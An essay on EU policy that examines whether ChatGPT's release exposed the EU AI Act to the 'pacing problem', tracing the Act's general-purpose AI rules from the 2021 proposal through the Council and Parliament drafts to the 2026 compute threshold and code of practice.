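# Did ChatGPT expose the EU AI Act to the pacing problem?

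## The pacing problem and the AI Act as proposed in 2021

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, it had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that runs on such a model, appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating. The Act they adopted in 2024 has a full chapter on general-purpose models. People disagree about whether this sequence exposed the Act to the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, leaving a gap in oversight. Some think the text was obsolete before it became law, while others think lawmakers noticed a gap and closed it before the law applied to anyone.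 They mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as keeping up. Both sides gained new evidence in July 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's strictest duties.

### The claim and the objections to it

Writers on the pacing problem usually cite Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he says that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) had already covered the problem at greater length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays.

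Marchant complained that many statutes assume conditions won't change. In 1990, for example, the US Congress set a series of increasingly strict duties for places with too much ozone in the air, all based on a limit of 0.12 parts per million. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the series of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Marchant also complained that institutions are getting slower. Legislatures take up a subject when a crisis forces them to and may not return to it for decades, agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and a single court case can run for years.

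Marchant measured the speed of technology by doubling times for transistors on a chip, DNA sequences in a public database and hosts on the internet. He had no comparable measure for the slowness of law, and relied on case histories and many quotations from experts who felt that the law was behind. He also granted that delay is sometimes right, and thought in 2011 that it was too early for rules on nanotechnology.

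In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) had already questioned the idea that law falls behind technology, arguing that it treats the progress of both as measurable. She asked what goes wrong when a technology makes new conduct possible, and found four kinds of problem. The conduct may need a new rule, it may be unclear whether an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. These problems need different remedies, and she doubted that clever "technology-neutral" drafting could prevent them without help from agencies, courts and law reform bodies.

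Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, accepts that legislation is slow but argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers should mostly not chase technology, because general law already covers most of what new tools do. His best example is defamation. Existing law can address ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, because liability for defamation has never required a human author. It requires that someone publish a false and damaging statement and be at fault, and a company can be at fault in how it designs a machine or in leaving the statement up once it knows about it. Courts can work this out case by case from the facts, whereas a legislature has to guess. On this view, some lag is useful because it gives people time to understand a problem before legislating.

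Dickinson relies on an old distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets its content in advance, while a standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves the content to whoever applies it later. Rules give certainty but become outdated, while standards can adapt. This argument has considerable merit, but one of his own examples fits it badly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s, punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. As computers spread, that broad wording threatened to cover employees who checked private email at work. Lower courts disagreed about it for decades until the Supreme Court narrowed its meaning in 2021. Broad wording can therefore become outdated too, and judges can be as slow as legislators. Dickinson also concedes that fault is hard to prove when an opaque neural network causes harm. His remedy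 depends on someone suing, which a job applicant silently rejected by software is unlikely to do.

"Law cannot keep pace" therefore runs several claims together, and the history of the AI Act could bear out one while contradicting another. Three questions separate them:

1. *Was the text out of date before lawmakers adopted it?* The thing to compare with the market here is the draft of April 2021. A yes would mean that drafting takes longer than the technology stands still. But a draft binds nobody, and lawmakers can still change it.
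2. *How long did lawmakers take to respond?* This depends on when the clock starts (when the technology exists, or when the public notices it) and when it stops (an agreed text, an adopted law, or duties that a company must actually meet).
3. *Can officials keep the adopted rules current?* This turns on the powers in the Act to change details without a new law, and on whether anyone uses them in time.

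### How the EU makes a law

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then amend them and decide whether to adopt them. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Parliament's summary of the proposal, describes the two as acting "on an equal footing". Each settles its own version, and their negotiators then meet the Commission in a "trilogue" to agree on one text, which Parliament and Council must both adopt. The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation.

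EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) dates the proposal to 21 April 2021 and its adoption to 13 June 2024, almost 38 months later. Before the proposal, the Commission set up an expert group in 2018 and consulted the public from February to June 2020, receiving 1,215 contributions. An internal review board rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020 and passed a revised one in March 2021, a month before publication. The 2021 proposal therefore relied on evidence that the Commission had largely gathered by mid-2020.

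After a law is adopted, the Commission can use two kinds of measure without repeating the whole legislative procedure. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of the law, and Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law, under the oversight of committees of member states.

### The design of the 2021 proposal

The Commission modelled its proposal on how the EU regulates toys, machinery and medical devices. The law sets out what those products must achieve, and following technical standards is one way to achieve it. The manufacturer demonstrates conformity before selling the product, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. This approach suits products that leave the factory with a known function, and the proposal treats AI systems as such products.

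How much a provider must do depends on risk, and risk depends on use. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the commentary that accompanied the proposal in April 2021, distinguishes three levels:

- *Unacceptable risk.* The proposal bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm.
- *High risk.* Providers may sell these systems if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security.
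- *Low or minimal risk.* Spam filters and video games belong here, along with most other AI, and the proposal leaves them alone.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a web page announcing the plan, lists four levels of risk. The additional level, "limited risk", corresponds to a few transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

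The proposal treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection under EU law, for instance in robot-assisted surgery, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. Providers assess Annex III systems themselves, except those for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, which need an outside assessor. Providers then register the system in a public EU database, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment if they substantially change the system.

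The central concept in the 2021 proposal is *intended purpose*, which means the use that the provider states for a system in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission took the idea from product-safety law and stated explicitly that a system's classification depends on its specific purpose as well as on what it can do.

### A hiring tool and a general-purpose model

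Suppose a company sells software that it advertises for reading job applications and ranking the candidates. The software is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, including the screening and filtering of applications. The company, which built the software and knows it best, is the provider. Before the first sale, it must examine the training data for bias, document how the software works, design the software so that a person can oversee it, and complete the conformity assessment.

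A developer may offer a model that ranks CVs equally well, but can also write code and translate contracts, without specifying a use. Annex III lists only specific uses, so the developer has none of the high-risk duties. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on the model and sells it as one, the firm has stated a purpose and takes on all of those duties. It must answer for training data it never saw and for behaviour it can test only from outside, while the developer, who could answer, has no duty to. If a recruiter instead pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, it is even less clear who has the duties, because it is hard to identify any provider who stated that purpose.

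In Bennett Moses's scheme, this is an old rule that covers too little. Someone is still responsible for the hiring tool, but it is the party least able to meet that responsibility. A flaw from one developer can also pass into hundreds of tools, and a different firm must check each one.

In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Tekla Emborg took this as a demonstration of Marchant's point: the proposal covered only systems "designed for specific purposes" and did not anticipate large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. That is slightly too strong, because the proposed definition of AI included software that generates "content" and so covered chatbots. But the proposal would have required little more of a product like ChatGPT than telling users that they were talking to a machine, which they already knew. A separate duty to label artificial material that looks authentic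 applied to images, audio and video but not to text.

### What the Commission promised about the future

The Commission considered the risk of obsolescence. In the memorandum, it called the framework "comprehensive and future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices", and it also described the definition of AI and the measures to support innovation as "future-proof". It promised "flexible mechanisms" that would let the law adapt as technology evolved.

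Several of the proposal's provisions resemble remedies that Marchant had listed ten years earlier. The proposal set broad principles for high-risk systems and let providers choose the technical means of meeting them. It defined AI by what software does and listed the techniques that qualified in a separate annex, which the Commission could update by delegated act. The Commission could add uses to Annex III in the same way. It would also have to assess regularly whether Annex III needed an update, and publish an evaluation of the whole law five years after the law began to apply.

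*Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation*, a journal article on the Act, treats the definition of AI and the risk-based approach as separate influences on how well the law will age. The 2021 text supports this separation, because its definition was wide enough to cover ChatGPT but its risk levels included no useful category for it. Dickinson could point out that the problem arose from the closed list of uses, which is a rule, and not from the broad requirements, which are closer to standards. But intended purpose was an established concept inherited from general product law, much the sort he trusts, and it fitted badly because ChatGPT had no single purpose to state.

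The power to update Annex III could not have fixed this. The Commission meant the list for uses whose risks had "already materialised" or would probably do so soon, and it could add new uses only within the areas set by the law. It could have added a new way of using AI to monitor employees, but not a duty on the developer of a model with no stated use, because that required new articles, which only Parliament and the Council could adopt. Critics had pointed to general-purpose AI in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when both institutions could still amend any part of the text.

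## How general-purpose AI entered the Act, and what ChatGPT changed

The first warnings came in the public consultation on the Commission's proposal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August 2021. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, described a problem very close to the hiring-tool one in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They imagined a firm adapting a model such as GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, for legal or medical decisions. They found it unclear whether the developer or the adapting firm had to meet the requirements, and urged the Commission to act "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". They also wanted the Commission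 to be able to add new areas to Annex III, because an AI assistant that gives people financial or medical advice seemed to fall outside the eight areas already listed.

### Three Council drafts

The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it writes the drafts. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can serve many purposes. Selling or using such a system would not by itself trigger any duties under the Act, but anyone who gave it a high-risk purpose, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which these systems did not count as having an intended purpose.

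In the hiring example, the small firm would still have been responsible for a model it had not built. The Commission's proposal had the same effect without saying so, and the Slovenian presidency made it explicit. The presidency explained in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) that a developer may have little or no influence over whether the finished product complies. That is true of how a firm sells and supervises a hiring tool, but hardly true of the data the developer used to train the model.

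The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made the opposite case. It cited the burden on small firms and stressed that even developers could not fully predict what their systems would do. GPT-3, for example, had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. The institute wanted developers to undergo an outside assessment before selling their systems. It noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already suggested covering these systems.

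France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If customers could put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, its developer had to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, documentation, instructions for use, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Because "intended purpose" was an awkward concept for these systems, developers were to read it as "possible use" wherever it appeared in the high-risk rules. Developers would assess their own systems and give firms further down the chain the information those firms needed to comply.

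The French draft had two large exemptions. One covered small and medium-sized companies, however capable their systems were. The other covered any developer that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. So the developer in the hiring example would have had to examine its training data, unless it could credibly tell customers not to use the model for recruitment or anything else on the high-risk list.

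In the second half of 2022, the Czech presidency extended the duties and postponed them. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adopted implementing acts to adapt those requirements. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to do so. Member states would "keep the final say", and developers could still opt out by excluding high-risk uses.

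Neither civil society groups nor business lobbyists had wanted this. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society organisations asked in October for developers to have duties before they put systems on the market. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of a risk-based law.

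According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions on general-purpose systems had not changed since late September. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the full text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December.

### Parliament turns to foundation models

Parliament had done less. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led its work on the Act as rapporteurs. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal article written during the later negotiations, points out that their draft report of April 2022 largely kept the Commission's approach. In February 2023, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, was "not going to be covered" in depth.

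A month later he had changed his mind. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, the rapporteurs presented a plan for general-purpose AI. Meyer (2023) reported in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* that the plan would require outside audits of a system's performance, predictability and safety, and a record of the risks its developer could not reduce. After further negotiation, Parliament adopted its position on 14 June.

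The result was Article 28b, on "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Parliament moved the duties from the finished system to the underlying model. The duties applied to every foundation model, whether or not it could be used for a high-risk purpose, so a developer could no longer avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions.

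Before release, developers had to show through design, testing and analysis that they had dealt with foreseeable risks. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) notes that Article 28b bound only model providers, not users, and added further duties for generative AI, including disclosing the copyrighted material used in training. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, thought GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market at once if the text had been in force.

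### The resistance of November 2023 and the final deal

The trilogue negotiators therefore had two different designs to consider. On 24 October 2023 they seemed close to a tiered compromise with the strictest duties for the most powerful models, but the compromise nearly collapsed on 9 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), opponents at a Council working group meeting rejected any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Germany, France and Italy now wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct, with no binding duties or sanctions. The German company Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral had argued that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American and Chinese competitors.

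On 19 November the Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but softened the duties. The text also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term in the final Act. The Spanish presidency built on this text in a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), and assured governments that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations". Negotiators reached a deal in December.

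The final Act has two tiers. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, lists the duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

- keep technical documentation of the model;
- give firms that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

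Providers of openly licensed models have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. The Act uses this category for risks from the most capable models, which it identifies partly by the computation used to train them. Providers of these models, open or closed, must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The draft of 28 November would have made every provider evaluate its model, but the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. Self-regulation remained only as a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with binding duties.

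The small firm building the hiring tool now has a legal right to information about the model it builds on, which the 2021 proposal did not give it. But the firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, and the basic duties do not require the model's developer to meet the high-risk standards for training data. The French draft of May 2022 would have required this, at least of a large developer that had not opted out. The final Act covers more developers than the drafts written before ChatGPT, but imposes lighter duties on most of them.

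### What ChatGPT caused

People who think ChatGPT had a large effect on the Act usually start from a Reuters story of spring 2023, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. In it, Coulter and Mukherjee found that the 108-page proposal of 2021 used the word "chatbot" only once. They quoted Tudorache's February remark and described how a small group of members had "hammered out" new rules in 11 days in April.

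The word count is evidence of what the Commission had in mind in 2021, but it doesn't explain why Parliament acted in 2023. In the 11 days in April, Parliament's negotiators finished a text on a subject they had been working on since at least mid-March. That period began on 17 April, when the two rapporteurs, according to four people at the meetings, proposed that companies disclose copyrighted training material. *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a draft dated 14 April, already contains a long Article 28b with a clause on such disclosure. It even has provisions that would make developers collect identity documents from their business customers.

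All of this still happened after ChatGPT, and Tudorache's reversal is hard to explain without it. He might have meant in February only that Parliament would not write rules for generated content, as distinct from general-purpose AI, but his 2022 report had no special regime for general-purpose AI either. The most direct evidence is an open letter from the European Parliament (2023), in which the twelve members working on the Act wrote that public access to powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". They called the Act a tool for specific high-risk uses and committed themselves to adding rules for foundation models. They also conceded the main point of the pacing problem, writing that progress was "faster and more unpredictable than policy-makers around the world have anticipated". The letter is a political document, but its signatories wrote the rules and had little reason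 to invent this motive.

The Council's text, which ambassadors approved twelve days before ChatGPT was released, is evidence for the other side. It is also the best available guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT. Parliament would have negotiated with a Council that already wanted duties for general-purpose systems, and some version of them would probably have become law. But those duties would have covered only systems that could be put to a high-risk use, and developers could have opted out. The duties would also not have applied until the Commission adopted implementing acts. If the law had still entered into force in August 2024, the Commission would have had until February 2026 to adopt them, six months after the duties in the enacted law began to apply.

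ChatGPT therefore probably did not decide whether the Act would cover general-purpose AI. It had more influence on the decision to place duties on the model itself, regardless of its use, and to write them into the text of the law. It also brought copyright into the Act. This is an inference, because nobody can know how Parliament would have bargained without ChatGPT.

### Slowness, choice or lobbying

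The best-known headline for the pacing story is Volpicelli's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (2023), a Politico article of 7 March that said the chatbot was sending lawmakers "back to the drawing board". Ten days later, the news service MLex replied in *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023) that governments had been debating how to treat such systems before ChatGPT's release. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties likewise complained in AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) that experts had told officials early on to regulate systems with a range of uses. ChatGPT certainly upset Parliament's plan, but the Council's plan hardly changed until the trilogues.

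Emborg, writing on Verfassungsblog just after the December deal, added that the gap in the 2021 proposal had "haunted" all three institutions through the final weeks. *Paving the path* instead calls the gap "a conscious policy choice" that lawmakers later reversed. It infers this from the Slovenian draft and the rapporteurs' report of April 2022, neither of which gave general-purpose systems their own rules. The inference works for Slovenia, which discussed these systems and excluded them, but it is weaker for the Commission, because neither document shows what its officials were thinking in April 2021. Even a conscious choice can become outdated, and Slovenia's rested on the assumption that the firm giving a system its purpose could answer for it. That assumption looked much worse once millions of people were using a product with no particular purpose.

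Uuk rejects the story of failure. He thinks ChatGPT made an existing gap "politically impossible to ignore", and that the institutions then revised the text, as a legislature should. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, where he helped to shape these provisions, so he is judging a process in which he took part and which gave his side much of what it wanted. The dates support his account, with one exception. He describes the Slovenian draft as the "first move" towards separate treatment of general-purpose AI, although its Article 52a excluded these systems from the rules. He was more critical at the time. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained that the text "still fails to address the harms". His later reading is partly defensible, since Article 52a put the subject before the Council and gave other governments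 something to amend.

Lawmakers who adapt quickly also risk writing rules that soon become outdated. MLex reported that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, warned at a European Parliament event on 7 March 2023 against rewriting laws to suit "the latest fad", since such laws would be out of date at once. Five days earlier, Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, had similarly said that the EU would not regulate ChatGPT, a specific application that others would soon follow. Their concern was reasonable for chatbots, but the lawmakers did not write a law specific to them. The final drafts define general-purpose AI models by whether they can competently perform many distinct tasks, which GPT-3 arguably could in 2020 and the models of 2026 certainly can. The copyright duties more clearly reflect the concerns of 2023, when lawsuits over training data were in the news, though that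 dispute has lasted.

Others think that companies kept the gap open, and that speed doesn't explain it at all. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, cites internal documents showing that large technology companies tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act. Its follow-up, *Byte by byte* (2023), describes a similar campaign against rules for foundation models, with support from major member states. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament held in 2023, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. For senior Commission officials the share was 86 per cent.

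Meeting counts measure lobbyists' access, not their influence. By Corporate Europe Observatory's own account, the "fierce" campaign was a response to the prospect of including general-purpose AI, so it cannot explain why the Commission had originally left it out. The events of November 2023 are much better evidence of lobbying's influence. Three large governments, backed by companies from their own countries, tried to remove the binding duties. Slow understanding was not the reason, because by then everyone in the negotiations knew what ChatGPT was and had a draft to deal with it. But the resistance delayed the deal by only about a month and ended in weaker duties, so it explains the content of the final rules better than their timing.

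### The lag in months

The law's response to ChatGPT can look fast or slow depending on where one stops the clock. Counting from 30 November 2022, and rounding to whole months:

| Step | Date | Months since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its position | 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| Negotiators reach a deal | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| First duties for model providers | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
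| Commission gains enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 44 |

The EU took a year to agree on a new regime for 27 countries. That is quick for EU law but slow compared with the spread of ChatGPT, which Emborg reports reached 100 million users in two months. But drafting and negotiation account for little more than a quarter of the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the date the Commission can start issuing fines. More than half, 24 months, came after the Act was in force, because lawmakers gave companies a year to prepare and then delayed fines by another year. Marchant's complaint about slow institutions doesn't fit that part of the delay well, since lawmakers chose it.

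The record looks worse from an earlier starting point. The first duties came 48 months after the consultation replies of August 2021, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. The end point is not quite fixed either, because models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, 56 months after ChatGPT's release.

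## How the Act can be updated without a new law

The AI Act took 38 months to pass, which is too long to repeat whenever AI changes. Lawmakers therefore gave the European Commission several ways to adjust the rules or add detail to them on its own. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does much of this work.

| Device | What it can change | Who can block it | Used by December 2026? |
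|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | High-risk uses, the computing threshold, documentation rules | Parliament or the Council | No sign of it for uses or the threshold |
| Designation | The status of a single model | Nobody in advance | No reliable public record |
| Implementing act | Procedures | A committee of member states | Yes |
| Code of practice | How companies can meet the duties for models | Neither Parliament nor the Council | Yes, July 2025 |
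| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of the Act | Nobody, though courts can disagree | Yes, July 2025 |

### Delegated acts and the list of high-risk uses

Article 97 sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission drafts the act, consults national experts and notifies Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so an act that meets little opposition takes effect. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years at a time, and Parliament or the Council can revoke it sooner.

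Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory passage on these powers, lists what the Commission may change. These include the high-risk uses, the conditions for exempting a system from the high-risk category, the documentation for systems and models, and the criteria for systemic risk. The list omits the main duties of model providers and the definition of AI, which the 2021 proposal left open to such updates.

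Article 7 lets the Commission use this power to amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. As in the 2021 proposal, the Commission can add uses only within the areas already there, and a new use must be at least as risky as the existing ones. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. Clarke and colleagues had asked for a power to add areas as well, but lawmakers did not grant it, so adding one would still take a new law. Pagallo (2025) notes in *LLMs meet the AI Act* that the Commission must review the list every year and consider every four years whether the annex needs new areas.

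The Commission does not appear to have used Article 7 so far. It has had little reason to, because the duties for Annex III uses will not apply until December 2027.

### The computing threshold

The most disputed number is the computing threshold in Article 51. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Council of the EU draft of November 2023 had set the threshold at 10²⁶, with a separate test of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Lawmakers cut the computing threshold to a tenth of that and made the number of users one of several criteria for designating individual models.

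A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of training tokens (the pieces of words it learns from). Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data:

- a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold;
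- a model with 120 billion parameters takes 6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above it.

The developer of the larger model must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, while the developer of the smaller one has only the basic duties, although customers might not notice any difference. The smaller model could also cross the threshold before release if its developer used a little over 10²⁴ FLOP to improve it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and producing artificial training data.

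The measure leaves out computation after release. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better when they write more. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 100-token answer from the smaller model takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. An answer with 10,000 tokens of working takes a hundred times as much and may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same. Caputo therefore thought that the threshold might miss the real source of new capabilities unless regulators stretched the word "training" quite far. That is only partly right, because developers train models to reason before they release them, and Recital 111 counts that training.

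The Act addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold that it judges to be as capable or to have as much impact as those above it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of users, how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, so they would suit a small model that reasons at length and acts on a computer. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026.

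The threshold can also catch too many models. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As these improve, a fixed threshold still covers models that have fallen behind. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Raising the threshold would exclude the models that have fallen behind, but more small, efficient models would then be covered only if they were designated.

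Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" update the threshold "when necessary". It planned to brief governments in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made the review a priority for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵. This is the clearest case so far in which the Commission could have updated an ageing rule quickly and did not.

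### The code of practice and the guidelines

The code of practice explains how model providers can meet duties that the Act states only briefly. The AI Office led the drafting, with input from experts, companies and civil society groups. The Act required the code to be finished by 2 May 2025. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) dates its publication to 10 July, about ten weeks late, which left companies just over three weeks before their duties began. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

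Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission also lists Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong" path. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). TechInformed found no Chinese company on the list.

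Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and they cannot be sure the AI Office will accept their case. This makes the code less voluntary than it sounds. The Commission could also threaten to impose common rules by implementing act if there was no adequate code by August 2025. But the binding duties come from the Act, and Meta's refusal to sign did not shut it out of the European market. The arrangement seems defensible as long as the AI Office accepts other methods, which will only become clear when it judges a company that didn't sign.

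The Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions of the code, especially as technical standards appear. The Commission could also approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. It will probably not do so soon, since the note on priorities for 2026 listed secondary legislation on codes of practice among the work to set aside.

A week after the code, the Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. Their main test is again based on computation, and it covers models that were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The small firm with the hiring tool could therefore retrain the 100-billion-parameter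 model on old job applications without taking on a model provider's duties, unless it used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which few small firms could afford. The Commission can revise these figures at any time, but they bind only its own practice, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

### Who controls the updates

These procedures give officials a say in matters that elected lawmakers might have wanted to debate. During the negotiations, the Spanish presidency wanted implementing acts wherever possible, because governments have more influence over them, and its draft used one for the threshold. Parliament preferred delegated acts, which it can block, and the final Article 51 uses a delegated act. Parliament and the Council also receive the Commission's drafts of these acts at the same time as national experts.

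These safeguards are reasonably strong for delegated acts, but they don't apply to the code and the guidelines, the tools the Commission has used most visibly. A veto can also only block a change. If the Commission leaves an outdated threshold alone, Parliament can protest, but changing the number in the Act would need a proposal from the Commission.

Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, would prefer a law that needs less updating. He favours technology-neutral drafting, which regulates uses or effects regardless of the technology behind them. He thinks the Commission followed this principle in 2021 but lawmakers then abandoned it, adopting several overlapping definitions of AI and a threshold tied to the models current at the time. He fears a law that always needs revising and is always late. The EU's 2000 rules on electronic money, for example, became obsolete after services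 such as PayPal appeared, but lawmakers didn't replace them until 2009.

His objection is strong against the threshold, which measures one input to one way of building models and was bound to become outdated. It is weaker against the chapter as a whole, because the Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, wording that the Spanish presidency defended in 2023 as technology-neutral. The 2021 text was more neutral still, but it had no useful category for ChatGPT. Updating the electronic money rules also required a new law, whereas a delegated act could change the threshold within months.

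Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked experts about this in a "Policy Delphi", a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and campaign groups, with very few from industry. One question was how likely the Act's risk-based approach was to prove future-proof as general-purpose AI became more capable. Of the roughly 21 people who answered, about 34 per cent thought it likely or very likely, 24 per cent unlikely or very unlikely, and 43 per cent chose the middle option. The optimists therefore outnumbered the pessimists by about two people.

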